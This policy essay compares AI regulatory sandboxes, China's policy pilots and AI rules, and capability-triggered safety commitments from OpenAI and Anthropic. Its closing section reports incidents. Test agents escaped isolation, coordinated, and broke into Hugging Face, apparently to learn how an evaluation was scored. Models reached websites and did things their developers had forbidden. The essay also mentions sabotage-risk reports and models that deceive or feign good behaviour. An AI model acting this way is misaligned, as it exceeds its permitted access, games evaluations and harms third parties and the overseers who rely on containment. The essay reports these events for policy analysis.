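American programmes offer companies more regulatory relief. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 lets a state office sign an agreement with a company to reduce its fines or give it time to fix a violation. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which the company Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions for common medicines. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could act alone. The Act has a sunset clause, and in 2025 legislators extended its expiry date to July 2027.

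Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, provides for a sandbox. A company can test an AI system in it for up to three years without some of the licences it would normally need. IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025) also lists a sandbox that Delaware has approved.

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025 to let companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. The White House science and technology office would run the programme and could overrule an agency that refused a waiver. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless this Congress passes it.

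The British government proposed its AI Growth Lab in October 2025 and took evidence on it until January 2026. The lab would extend the FCA's sandbox model to other sectors, such as health care and transport, and could go further by suspending parts of the law during a test. Ministers would need Parliament to give them that power.

| Programme | Who may enter | What it relaxes | Time limit | Liability and enforcement | What officials publish or report |
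|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA sandbox | Firms of any size with a new product and a need to test it | Some of the FCA's own rules | Usually six months | Firm stays liable to customers | Names of firms that start testing |
| EU AI Act | AI developers; small firms have priority | Fines, and some limits on reusing data | Set in each plan | Firm stays liable for damage | Yearly reports; a firm's own exit report only if it and the authority agree |
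| Utah | Companies that sign an agreement with the state | Fines and deadlines for fixing violations | 12 months, renewable once | Agreement can require compensation for users | Yearly report to legislators |
| Texas | Applicants with a plan for handling harm | Some state rules, but not the AI law's own bans | 36 months, extendable | State can't punish breaches of a waived rule | Yearly report to legislators |
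| SANDBOX Act (bill) | Applicants that describe risks and precautions | Federal regulations | Two years, renewable up to ten in total | Agencies can't enforce a waived rule | Yearly report to Congress |
| AI Growth Lab (proposal) | Firms with a licence to test | Selected legal requirements | Temporary; length undecided | Fines for breaking the licence | Undecided |

The American time limits are much longer than the FCA's. A company with a ten-year waiver can build its whole business around it, and officials may then find it hard to end the waiver even if the test goes badly. The programmes also cover reporting to the government in more detail than publishing results that competitors or outside researchers could use.

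In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) trace how lessons are supposed to reach EU lawmakers. Companies learn what a vague duty means in practice, national authorities and standards bodies combine their experiences, and the Commission adjusts the rules. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues think that some legal uncertainty helps because it makes companies and regulators work out the details together, and that fixing the rules too early would end this learning.

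That seems right for a duty such as "appropriate human oversight", whose meaning depends on the product. But somebody has to be able to combine the results, and the Commission can't compare them if one country records error rates and another records only whether the company was satisfied. The European Parliamentary Research Service also warns that companies may choose the least strict sandbox, in which case much of the evidence would come from the weakest tests. The Commission has drafted common rules and, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU consults on AI sandboxes*, took comments on them until 13 January 2026, but it hadn't adopted any by April.

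### Why a frontier model is hard to test this way

A sandbox is useful when a rule would otherwise stop a company from serving customers. The FCA's restricted licence was valuable because a start-up couldn't legally trade without a licence. But an American developer doesn't need permission to release a frontier model. A sandbox could waive some of the paperwork that state laws require, but the government would then lose information it needs to learn from the test.

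A sandbox also needs a limited group of users. A developer can limit access to a model on its own servers, but not to one whose weights it has published. Even with limited access, a small trial may miss rare problems. Suppose a dangerous answer occurs once in a million conversations. If 10,000 testers each have 20 conversations, the trial has about an 18% chance of producing at least one. If people have 100 million conversations a week after launch, the model will give about 100 dangerous answers a week.

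Deliberate misuse is even harder to observe. Somebody who wants help with a weapon is unlikely to volunteer for a trial in which a regulator checks names and reads the logs, so trial participants are less likely than future users to attempt misuse. The FCA warned of a milder version of this problem in 2015, when it said that cautious customers might distort test results by refusing to take part.

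The harm must also be small enough to stop or repair. When firms used digital currencies to send people's money abroad, the FCA often made them guarantee a full refund if the money was lost. No AI developer could make a comparable promise about an epidemic. The FCA also limits the scale of tests so that they don't put the financial system at risk, and it excludes some complex services, including deposit-taking and insurance underwriting. A frontier model is arguably harder to contain than a new bank, which is already too complicated for the original sandbox.

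The usual sequence also starts too late for some risks. The FCA wants a firm to have built its product before it applies. By then, someone could already have stolen a frontier model's weights, or the model could have caused damage during training or internal use. Regulators would learn almost nothing about those dangers from a customer trial.

### Uses that could be tested

A sandbox is more promising for a particular use of a frontier model than for the model as a whole. Suppose a developer wants its agent to pay household bills. A regulator could limit the trial to 2,000 volunteers and £200 per payment, require the developer to refund mistakes, and stop the trial if errors exceed an agreed rate. The regulator would then know in advance the most that one wrong payment could cost. Utah's prescription trial is similar, since it covers a defined task and starts with doctors checking the system's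 decisions.

Supervised release to a limited group of users could also help with a new model, provided the developer has already tested it for catastrophic risks. Officials could see how real customers use the model, whether the monitoring works and how quickly the developer can withdraw access. The results would be a poor basis for declaring the model safe, because a small trial misses rare and deliberate harms.

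Testing audit methods may be the best use of an AI sandbox. In 2027, the year before Illinois's audits begin, a regulator could ask a few developers to plant 20 weaknesses in a contained copy of a model. If an auditor finds 12 without being told where they are, its detection rate is 60%. The regulator could then compare detection rates between auditors, or for the same auditor with more and less access to the model.

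Two auditors working separately can also give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses there are that nobody planted. Suppose one finds 12 and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. The first auditor has found 8 of the second's 10, or 80%, which suggests that its 12 findings are about 80% of the total. The total would then be about 15, of which the two have found 14. This assumes that all the weaknesses are equally easy to find and that the auditors work independently. If both use the same tests, they will probably miss the same weaknesses, and the estimate will be too low.

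A regulator could also relax a rule for this kind of trial. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so a developer that lets in extra auditors could be giving the state evidence against itself. The attorney general could promise not to seek penalties for violations that the trial uncovered and the developer promptly fixed. Like the FCA's letters, the promise would last only for the trial and leave the developer liable to anyone it harmed. The regulator would have to publish the detection rates, or at least give them to every state writing audit rules.

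### Favouritism, weak safeguards and missing staff

Sandboxes help the companies they admit, which are often few. The FCA (2026) reports 629 applications and 172 acceptances between 2016 and the end of 2023. According to Cornelli and colleagues, the American financial regulator Hester Peirce has worried that a regulator hosting a sandbox could become a gatekeeper and slow innovation. A more basic objection is that, if admission helps companies raise money, it puts their rejected competitors at a disadvantage.

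Publishing the entry criteria and sharing the advice given to participants make favouritism harder. A regulator with more eligible applicants than places could also choose among them by lottery. This would be fairer, and it would solve much of the selection problem in the funding studies, because the losing applicants would be a proper comparison group. A lottery wouldn't help much at the AI frontier because there are so few developers, but a regulator could invite all of them to an audit trial. The appeal to the White House in Cruz's bill would make favouritism easier, since a company with political connections could use it to get around a sceptical agency.

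Weak safeguards are a more serious objection to sandboxes for AI than to sandboxes for most financial products. The FCA prefers to agree protections case by case, and admits that customers may suffer if the agreed protection proves too weak. It also considered requiring informed consent, as in clinical trials, but thought that less sophisticated customers might not understand which rights they were giving up. With AI, many of the people at risk may be non-customers who haven't consented to anything, such as the owner of a computer that an agent attacks.

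Legislators can respond by listing protections that no agreement may remove. Texas does this for the bans in its AI law, and the British government proposed to bar the Growth Lab from relaxing rules on safety, workers' rights and fundamental rights. A regulator can also require insurance or extra capital, which is reasonable when the worst plausible loss is a few million pounds. If the loss could be catastrophic, the activity shouldn't be in a sandbox.

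Staffing may limit how much these programmes can do. The FCA gives every firm a case officer, and it expected from the start that tailored authorisations would take a lot of staff time. EU authorities will also have to judge risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and they must provide the core service free to small companies. Buscemi and colleagues distinguish basic legal guidance, which a regulator can provide alone, from technical testing, which needs outside experts or specialist staff. They propose open-source testing tools that several countries could share.

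Large developers could pay for their own trials, as long as the money went to the regulator and didn't depend on the result. But experienced evaluators would still be scarce, and the EU's small AI Office would probably learn more from one well-designed audit trial than from advising twenty start-ups.

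## China's policy pilots and interim AI rules

For more than forty years, China's government has tested policies in a few cities or counties before deciding whether to apply them everywhere. Economists have studied how well the government learned from these pilots. China has also written its AI rules in small steps, although it generally applied each one to the whole country at once.

### Experimentation under hierarchy

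The German political scientist Sebastian Heilmann gave the best-known account of the Chinese method in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008). He calls it "experimentation under hierarchy" because local officials try out ideas but the central government decides which ones spread.

Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, describe how China usually tests a policy. A ministry announces a trial and either chooses the sites or invites volunteers. Each local government publishes its own plan, and the ministry may repeat the trial elsewhere in several waves. If the ministry thinks the policy worked, it promotes some sites as "demonstration zones" and then adopts the policy nationally. If not, the trial usually stops expanding, and officials seldom announce a cancellation. Carbon trading is one policy that went national, in 2021, after trials began in five cities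 and two provinces in 2011.

Heilmann thinks this method worked well where powerful people could gain from new private and international business. It largely failed to provide social goods, which would have required active public scrutiny and strict central enforcement. This is discouraging for AI safety, because preventing a catastrophe doesn't give officials new factories or economic growth to show for their work.

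But a pilot can be useful even if it doesn't measure anything accurately. *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (Heilmann, 2008), a paper on state-owned companies, finds that trials up to the mid-1990s wasted resources and left the companies' privileges intact. But the trials also gave managers and officials practice with new methods and weakened their attachment to the old system, which made larger reforms possible later.

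### Counting four decades of pilots

Wang and Yang searched a legal database at Peking University for government documents from 1980 to 2020 that used the Chinese terms for "experimentation points" and "experimental zones". They found 19,812 documents, about three-quarters of them from local governments, and grouped them into 633 experiments led by 98 central ministries and commissions. The experiments lasted a little over two years on average. About 46% never became national policy, so the government was not just trying out policies it had already decided to adopt.

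For each experiment, Wang and Yang compared average income per person at the chosen sites and at other places in the year before the trial. The chosen sites were richer in 80.7% of the experiments. If ministries had picked sites at random, that share would probably have been closer to half. The difference was statistically significant at the 10% level in 50.5% of the experiments, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

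The bias towards richer places was slightly stronger in simple experiments run by one ministry than in complex ones that involved several. This weakens the defence that richer places were chosen because they have better officials, who can carry out complicated trials. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias to political incentives. Ambitious local leaders took part in more trials, and when a new minister took office, provinces where he had once worked received 28.8% more of that ministry's experiments. The central government also avoided places with recent unrest.

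Local leaders had good reason to make a trial look successful. Taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22.3% higher probability of promotion, but taking part in a failed one was not. During a trial, local governments spent about 5% more in the policy area being tested, and leaders with more to gain from promotion increased spending further. When the policy went national, other local governments didn't make the same extra effort.

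### How a pilot misleads the government that runs it

Selection bias makes a policy look better than it is when pilots are concentrated in the places where the policy works best. Suppose a reform adds 2 percentage points to growth in rich counties and subtracts 1 point in poor ones, and half of all counties are poor. The average gain across all counties is 0.5 points. A pilot with eight rich counties and two poor ones would show a gain of 1.4 points, nearly three times as much, even if everyone measured the results honestly.

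A reform that gave county governments more control over their budgets followed a similar pattern. The early sites were much richer than average, and richer counties benefited. Later waves included many poorer counties, where growth suffered. Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out if the whole country had adopted the reform. The government eventually tried it in enough different places to reveal the losses, and never extended it nationwide.

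Effort bias is harder to remove than selection bias. Imagine that a farming policy has no effect, but each pilot county spends more on agriculture while the central government is watching. Harvests improve, and the ministry credits the policy. After the national rollout, nobody spends the extra money and the improvement disappears. Choosing sites by lottery would deal with selection bias, as it would in a sandbox, but officials at the chosen sites would still have the same reason to try unusually hard.

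A government could correct for both biases, so Wang and Yang tested whether China's did. They looked at counties that received unexpected money from land sales because of their terrain and changes in national interest rates. These windfalls were unrelated to whether a policy worked, yet when they doubled a pilot county's land revenue, the policy being tested was 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally. When a local leader left during a trial and a markedly more ambitious one took over, the chance of national adoption rose by 7.1 percentage points.

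Both tests suggest that ministries credited policies with results that came from money or effort. Wang and Yang estimate that the policies' effects on local growth shrank by 74% after the trial, so a policy that added one percentage point in the pilot would add about a quarter of a point elsewhere. Some shrinkage would occur even if the sites were perfectly chosen, because governments tend to adopt the policies with the best trial results, and some of those results are due to luck. The places that gained most from national adoption resembled the original sites, so biased pilots may also have widened the gap between rich and poor regions.

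The main findings remain in the peer-reviewed version, Wang and Yang (2025). However, the study covers only trials the central government had formally endorsed, and it doesn't estimate how China would have done without any pilots. A government that learns imperfectly from a trial may still avoid some disasters it would have caused by acting everywhere at once. Chinese officials who want promotion may experiment too much, whereas states in Callander and Harstad's model of a federation experiment too little.

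### Less room for local ideas

Local governments had less freedom to experiment by the time China began writing its AI rules. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traces policy ideas through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020. About 80% of the ideas first appeared in a local document, and nearly a quarter of those later became national pilots or directives. Adoption of a policy fell by about 40% after the politician who created it left office, which suggests that ideas spread partly because their creators promoted them.

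After 2013, local governments became twice as likely to copy central orders word for word. Officials who devised new policies had previously been more likely to be promoted, but they lost this advantage, and those who complied quickly gained a similar one. Luo and colleagues find that industrial policies imposed from above fitted local conditions 18–22% less well. For example, some provinces with little wind built wind farms on Beijing's orders.

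Experiments have continued, but *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* argues that pressure from above has made them obligatory. The paper examines two cities' attempts to attract foreign investment. Officials who are required to experiment have even less reason to report that an experiment failed.

### Four narrow sets of AI rules

China regulated AI services one type at a time. *中國擬人化AI服務新規上路 防範情感操縱成企業合規新挑戰* (吳, 2026) describes the sequence from recommendation algorithms and synthetic media to services that imitate people. The table adds the generative AI rules of 2023.

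| Rules for | In force since | Example of a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see | March 2022 | Let users switch off personalised recommendations |
| Synthetic media, such as realistic fake video | January 2023 | Label content that could mislead the public |
| Generative AI services for the public | August 2023 | Use lawful sources of training data |
| Services that imitate people and offer continuing emotional interaction | July 2026 | Remind users to take a break after two hours |

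The generative AI rules changed substantially in four months. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, published a draft in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no developer training on billions of web pages could do. The final version requires them to take effective steps to improve the data. The draft would also have given companies three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content, and it set its own fines. The regulator dropped both the deadline and the fines, and exempted organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

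DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) calls the revision significant. The revision corrected at least one obvious mistake, but the regulator made it before any company had worked under the rules, so, like Colorado's repeal, it reflected predictions rather than measured results. The rules are officially "interim" but have no expiry date.

The newest rules, which the Cyberspace Administration and four other bodies issued in April 2026, ban companion services from encouraging emotional dependence or emotionally manipulating users into bad decisions. Companies must also intervene when a user is in extreme distress. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike*, fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and up to 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) for serious harm to life or health. Officials can also close a service or stop it from registering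 new users, which is a much greater threat to a large company than the fines. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of the biggest platforms, had suspended their AI agent features by the time the rules took effect.

### The general AI law that hasn't arrived

China also considered a single broad AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, to be prepared for submission to the legislature. Geopolitechs reports that the 2025 plan dropped the draft law and included only a commitment to advance legislation for AI's healthy development.

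China sent mixed signals about AI legislation in 2026. In March the head of the legislature's standing committee promised more research on it, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). In May the State Council said it would speed up comprehensive AI legislation, and MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) lists data, computing power and algorithms among the areas to cover. "Comprehensive" could mean one law or a set of related ones.

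Legislators have begun to add AI rules to existing statutes. Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) describes a draft revision of the road traffic law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles. In November the standing committee ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, but People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) does not list a general AI law among the measures the committee passed.

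China used narrow rules to put a working set of duties in place quickly. All four sets of rules came into force after the EU proposed its AI Act and before the Act's high-risk duties begin. China was faster partly because its regulator can issue rules without a vote in the legislature and faces much less public opposition. Being able to issue rules this way also makes mistakes easier to correct, if someone finds them and is willing to report them.

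### What the regulator could learn from its own rules

China's AI rules mostly lack the main advantage of its policy pilots, a comparison group, because a rule that starts everywhere on the same day leaves no city unaffected. If the regulator had first introduced the two-hour reminder in ten randomly chosen cities, it could have compared how long people used companion services there and in the rest of the country. It can still learn something from the companies' records. If many more users stop just after two hours than just before, the reminder probably has some effect, though those users may simply open another app.

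People outside the government might not see the answer, because the Chinese government decides which pilots to publicise, and failed ones tend to disappear quietly. Ministries can still learn from internal reports, but secrecy keeps outsiders from telling them that the pilot sites were too rich or that local officials had spent extra money. Wang and Yang could identify these problems because the government had published thousands of routine documents, although their study came decades after many of the trials. The study doesn't test how secrecy affected learning, so it is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that more publication would have helped.

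Democracies can make the same mistakes with frontier AI. If a regulator tests independent audits on volunteers, the first volunteer will probably be a company with a large safety team, and it may assign its best people while officials are watching. The audit will look cheaper and more effective than it would at a reluctant company with few safety staff. The regulator could invite every frontier developer, record how many staff hours each audit takes, and publish the unsuccessful trials. It should also expect companies to put in less effort once audits become routine.

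### Catastrophic risk is mostly outside the rules

None of the four sets of rules specifically requires developers to test for or prevent catastrophic risk. They ban content that endangers national security, which could include instructions for a weapon, but they mainly address information, consumer protection and social stability. They also apply chiefly to services offered to the public, so a company could train a very dangerous model and run it internally largely outside their scope.

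China's rules on human-like services use audience size as one measure of risk. Hunton's *China's First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect* explains that a provider must submit a safety assessment when it launches such a service and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Audience size is a sensible guide to how many people could become emotionally dependent, but a poor guide to catastrophic risk, since a model that could help someone make a biological weapon may be dangerous with only fifty users.

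Chinese officials do discuss these dangers elsewhere. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But it is guidance, and companies face no penalties under it.

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, described plans that go further. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, safety standards would cover AI systems from development to use and aim to prevent loss of control. Developers would have to strengthen risk management and disclose safety risks, incidents and security weaknesses. Officials would regularly review how the rules work and change provisions that no longer fit. Companies would get transition periods and sandboxes for particular industries.

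These plans have no legal force yet, but they would fill the largest gap in the existing rules if China makes the standards binding and applies them before release. Wang Ruomeng also said that China would keep encouraging open AI development through 2030, and later standards won't help with models whose weights are already public.

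## Rules that switch on when a model reaches a danger threshold

In China, companion services must undergo safety assessments when they reach certain user counts, which are easy to check. A rule for catastrophic risk has to be triggered by something much harder to establish, such as whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. AI companies have had voluntary rules of this kind since 2023, and their record shows what happens as models approach the danger threshold.

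### What a trigger has to specify

A usable trigger specifies a capability, a test for it, and a safeguard that is required if the model has it. Suppose legislators worry about models that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The test could use a set of simulated company networks, and the safeguard could require the developer to offer the full model only to customers it has vetted. Legislators also have to decide what happens if the safeguard isn't ready. Usually, the developer has to wait until it is.

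The main attraction of a trigger rule is that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on the rule. Suppose the safeguard costs $50 million, and a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that any model will reach the threshold in the next five years. He expects the trigger rule to cost $2.5 million, while an immediate duty would cost the full $50 million. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% still gets the safeguard whenever she thinks it matters.

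The agreement is harder to uphold if the sceptic turns out to be wrong, because he then faces the whole $50 million and it may be cheaper to argue that the test is flawed. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical pledge from 2020 to pause if AI systems seemed to deceive people or feigned good behaviour. It argues that models have since done those things or come close, so companies should pause as if they had made the pledge. The post is right that people get used to behaviour they would once have called a red line, although such triggers are easy to pick in hindsight and "seemed to deceive" is too vague for a law.

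### From company policies to contingent statutes

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of a model's weights if the model passed a certain level of capability, for example in biology. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

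Holden Karnofsky set out the general case for such commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). He thought that even the most powerful models of the time couldn't yet pose catastrophic risks, so it was a good moment to agree on the terms. His second Carnegie paper, published that December, included a promise to delay a model's deployment if necessary.

Others wanted governments to make similar commitments. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* describes prominent researchers' proposal for a blueprint matching conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* calls for the most powerful countries to sign a treaty whose main duties would begin when red-line capabilities appeared. One objection was that countries would race to the threshold and hope they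 could stop there.

The law professor Martin Skladany develops the idea for domestic law in *Adaptive AI Laws*, published in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's Digest. He wants legislators to pass contingent statutes, whose duties take effect only if stated conditions arise. Some would branch like a decision tree, with one set of laws raising unemployment benefits if AI destroyed jobs and another improving sick leave if it created them. For regulating the models themselves, he prefers triggers and sliding scales. A law could, for example, ban developers from training models on research about human psychological weaknesses, either all at once when models reach a certain benchmark or topic by topic as they improve.

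A sliding scale makes measurement errors less serious. Suppose a trigger requires 1,000 hours of outside auditing once a model scores 80 on a test, while a sliding scale requires 25 hours for every point above 40. If a model whose true score is 82 scores 78 by chance, the trigger requires no audit, but the sliding scale still requires 950 hours instead of 1,050. Some safeguards can't be scaled this way, though, since a developer either releases a model's weights or doesn't.

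Skladany expects contingent laws to give companies stability because they would know in advance which duties could apply. But he also says that legislators could change the laws whenever technology or society changed, which would reduce that stability. He leaves open who chooses the benchmark and what happens when it stops working, which are the hardest questions. Legislative inertia does favor a contingent statute, though, because nobody has to win a new vote when the danger appears.

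### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two main levels of cyber capability. Roughly, a "High" model could remove an obstacle to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A "Critical" model could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

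In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as having reached the High threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls this a precaution, because the company had no definite proof that the model had reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI monitored use automatically and limited the most advanced cyber functions to vetted users.

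In August, OpenAI applied the same standard to GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, and said it could not rule out the Critical level. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model, and two days later it began a limited release to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

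The trigger worked in the sense that OpenAI classified the model and restricted it. But reaching the top level delayed the public release very little, because the framework allows a release if OpenAI judges its own safeguards good enough. Much of the protection then depends on whether people can get around the model's refusals.

OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in about seven months. A legislature that began writing rules for Critical models only after the first High classification would probably have been too late, which is a good argument for writing both sets of duties at once.

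### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic originally promised more than this. Its 2023 policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

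Anthropic revised the policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. The table lists the changes that affected the triggers most.

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Replaced preset tests with a written case that a model is well below a threshold; doubled the longest gap between full assessments to six months |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance |
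| 2.2 (May 2025) | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves its stricter security standard must stop |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Dropped the general pledge to pause |
| 3.1 and 3.4 (April and July 2026) | Redefined the threshold for automated AI research twice |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Some of these changes corrected mistakes. The 2023 policy required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help, but Anthropic later decided that the abilities it had specified weren't dangerous enough to justify those safeguards. Other changes followed small failures. In its log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It then allowed itself more time between tests,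 arguing that rushed tests were worse.

Anthropic started with specific rules and has moved towards principles. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, no longer has a fixed list of controls for future levels. Instead, a developer whose model reaches a threshold should make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. Schuett and colleagues recommended the opposite, that regulators start with broad principles and make the rules more specific as they learn more.

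Anthropic gives three reasons for version 3.0. The first is that capability levels were much more ambiguous than it had expected, so its tests couldn't show that a model had definitely crossed one. The second is that governments moved slowly and began to put competitiveness ahead of safety. The third is that one company can't meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

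Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In one, it has a significant lead over every competitor. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, in which case it must do the same. Neither covers a close race against at least one careless rival, which is probably when a pause would matter most. Later versions of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* add that Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases, and version 3.4 adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so, though nobody could hold the company to that statement of intent.

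The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has given up hard commitments and now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. He gives the company some credit for saying so openly rather than quietly breaking them later. Williams and Freund call the revision the most significant so far in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. LessWrong users discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether if-then commitments had ever implied that a company would pause alone. Karnofsky's account had mentioned escape clauses, but Anthropic's earlier wording contained a promise that didn't depend on competitors, so the critics seem right about what it had promised.

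Of Anthropic's reasons, only the argument about competitors justifies dropping the pledge. Ambiguous tests are a reason to apply safeguards earlier or demand better arguments, but they don't make a pause less useful. Anthropic could have made the argument about competitors in 2023, when it already expected that one company couldn't manage the later safeguards alone. By 2026, it had also learned that governments hadn't stepped in as it had hoped.

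### When the test runs out

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure longer ones.

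A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it and it can no longer distinguish between them. Evaluators can learn little from the few hard tasks that remain. Suppose a test has only five tasks that take people longer than 16 hours, and a model completes four. Its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%, so whether a rule with a 50% threshold takes effect would depend largely on luck.

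Tests for biological risk have a similar problem. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

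A regulator can respond with precautionary classification, which treats a model as dangerous until someone shows that it isn't. OpenAI did this in February. Suppose restricting a model costs $20 million, and releasing it without restrictions would cause an expected $1 billion of damage if it has the dangerous capability. Restriction is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model has the capability is above 2%, and a saturated test can rarely bring the estimate that low. Anthropic took a milder precaution with automated AI research. It decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and subjective. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

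However, precaution has a political drawback. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act, because being unable to rule out a danger is less persuasive than a failed safety test.

Regulators can also set wider margins, so that the duty begins well before the danger. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, horizons double every four months, and developers test every six months. If a model narrowly misses the trigger, its successor could have a time horizon 2.8 times as long by the next test, so the trigger has to be at about 14 hours. If the safeguard takes another six months to build, horizons could grow eightfold over the full year, and the trigger has to be at 5 hours. METR's tasks can still measure a 5-hour horizon well, but Mythos Preview passed that point long ago. Developers would therefore already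 have the duty, and some would have it for models that never become dangerous. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold safety margin, based on growth in computing, but the company dropped it because nobody could confidently predict how large the margin should be.

Duties tied to company size, as the FRONTIER Act's partly are, don't depend on testing the model, but they miss dangerous models from small companies. Size might work better as a reason to presume that a large developer's model has reached the threshold, unless the developer shows good evidence that it hasn't. If the tests were saturated, the developer couldn't provide that evidence, so the company with the most money would have a reason to pay for better tests.

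On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The limits would rely partly on a different measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

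Perplexity may still show improvement after models have passed every task in an ordinary test, but it measures prediction and has no direct connection to weapons or break-ins. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. OpenAI also left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

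### The summer incidents and the pauses

METR investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cybersecurity evaluation. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported since July that models under test did things their developers hadn't planned or had forbidden. Some models reached the internet and entered websites, so far without significant consequences.

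On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported for Time in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The company was also slowing releases, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*. In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models. InfoCom links this pause to a series of incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task.

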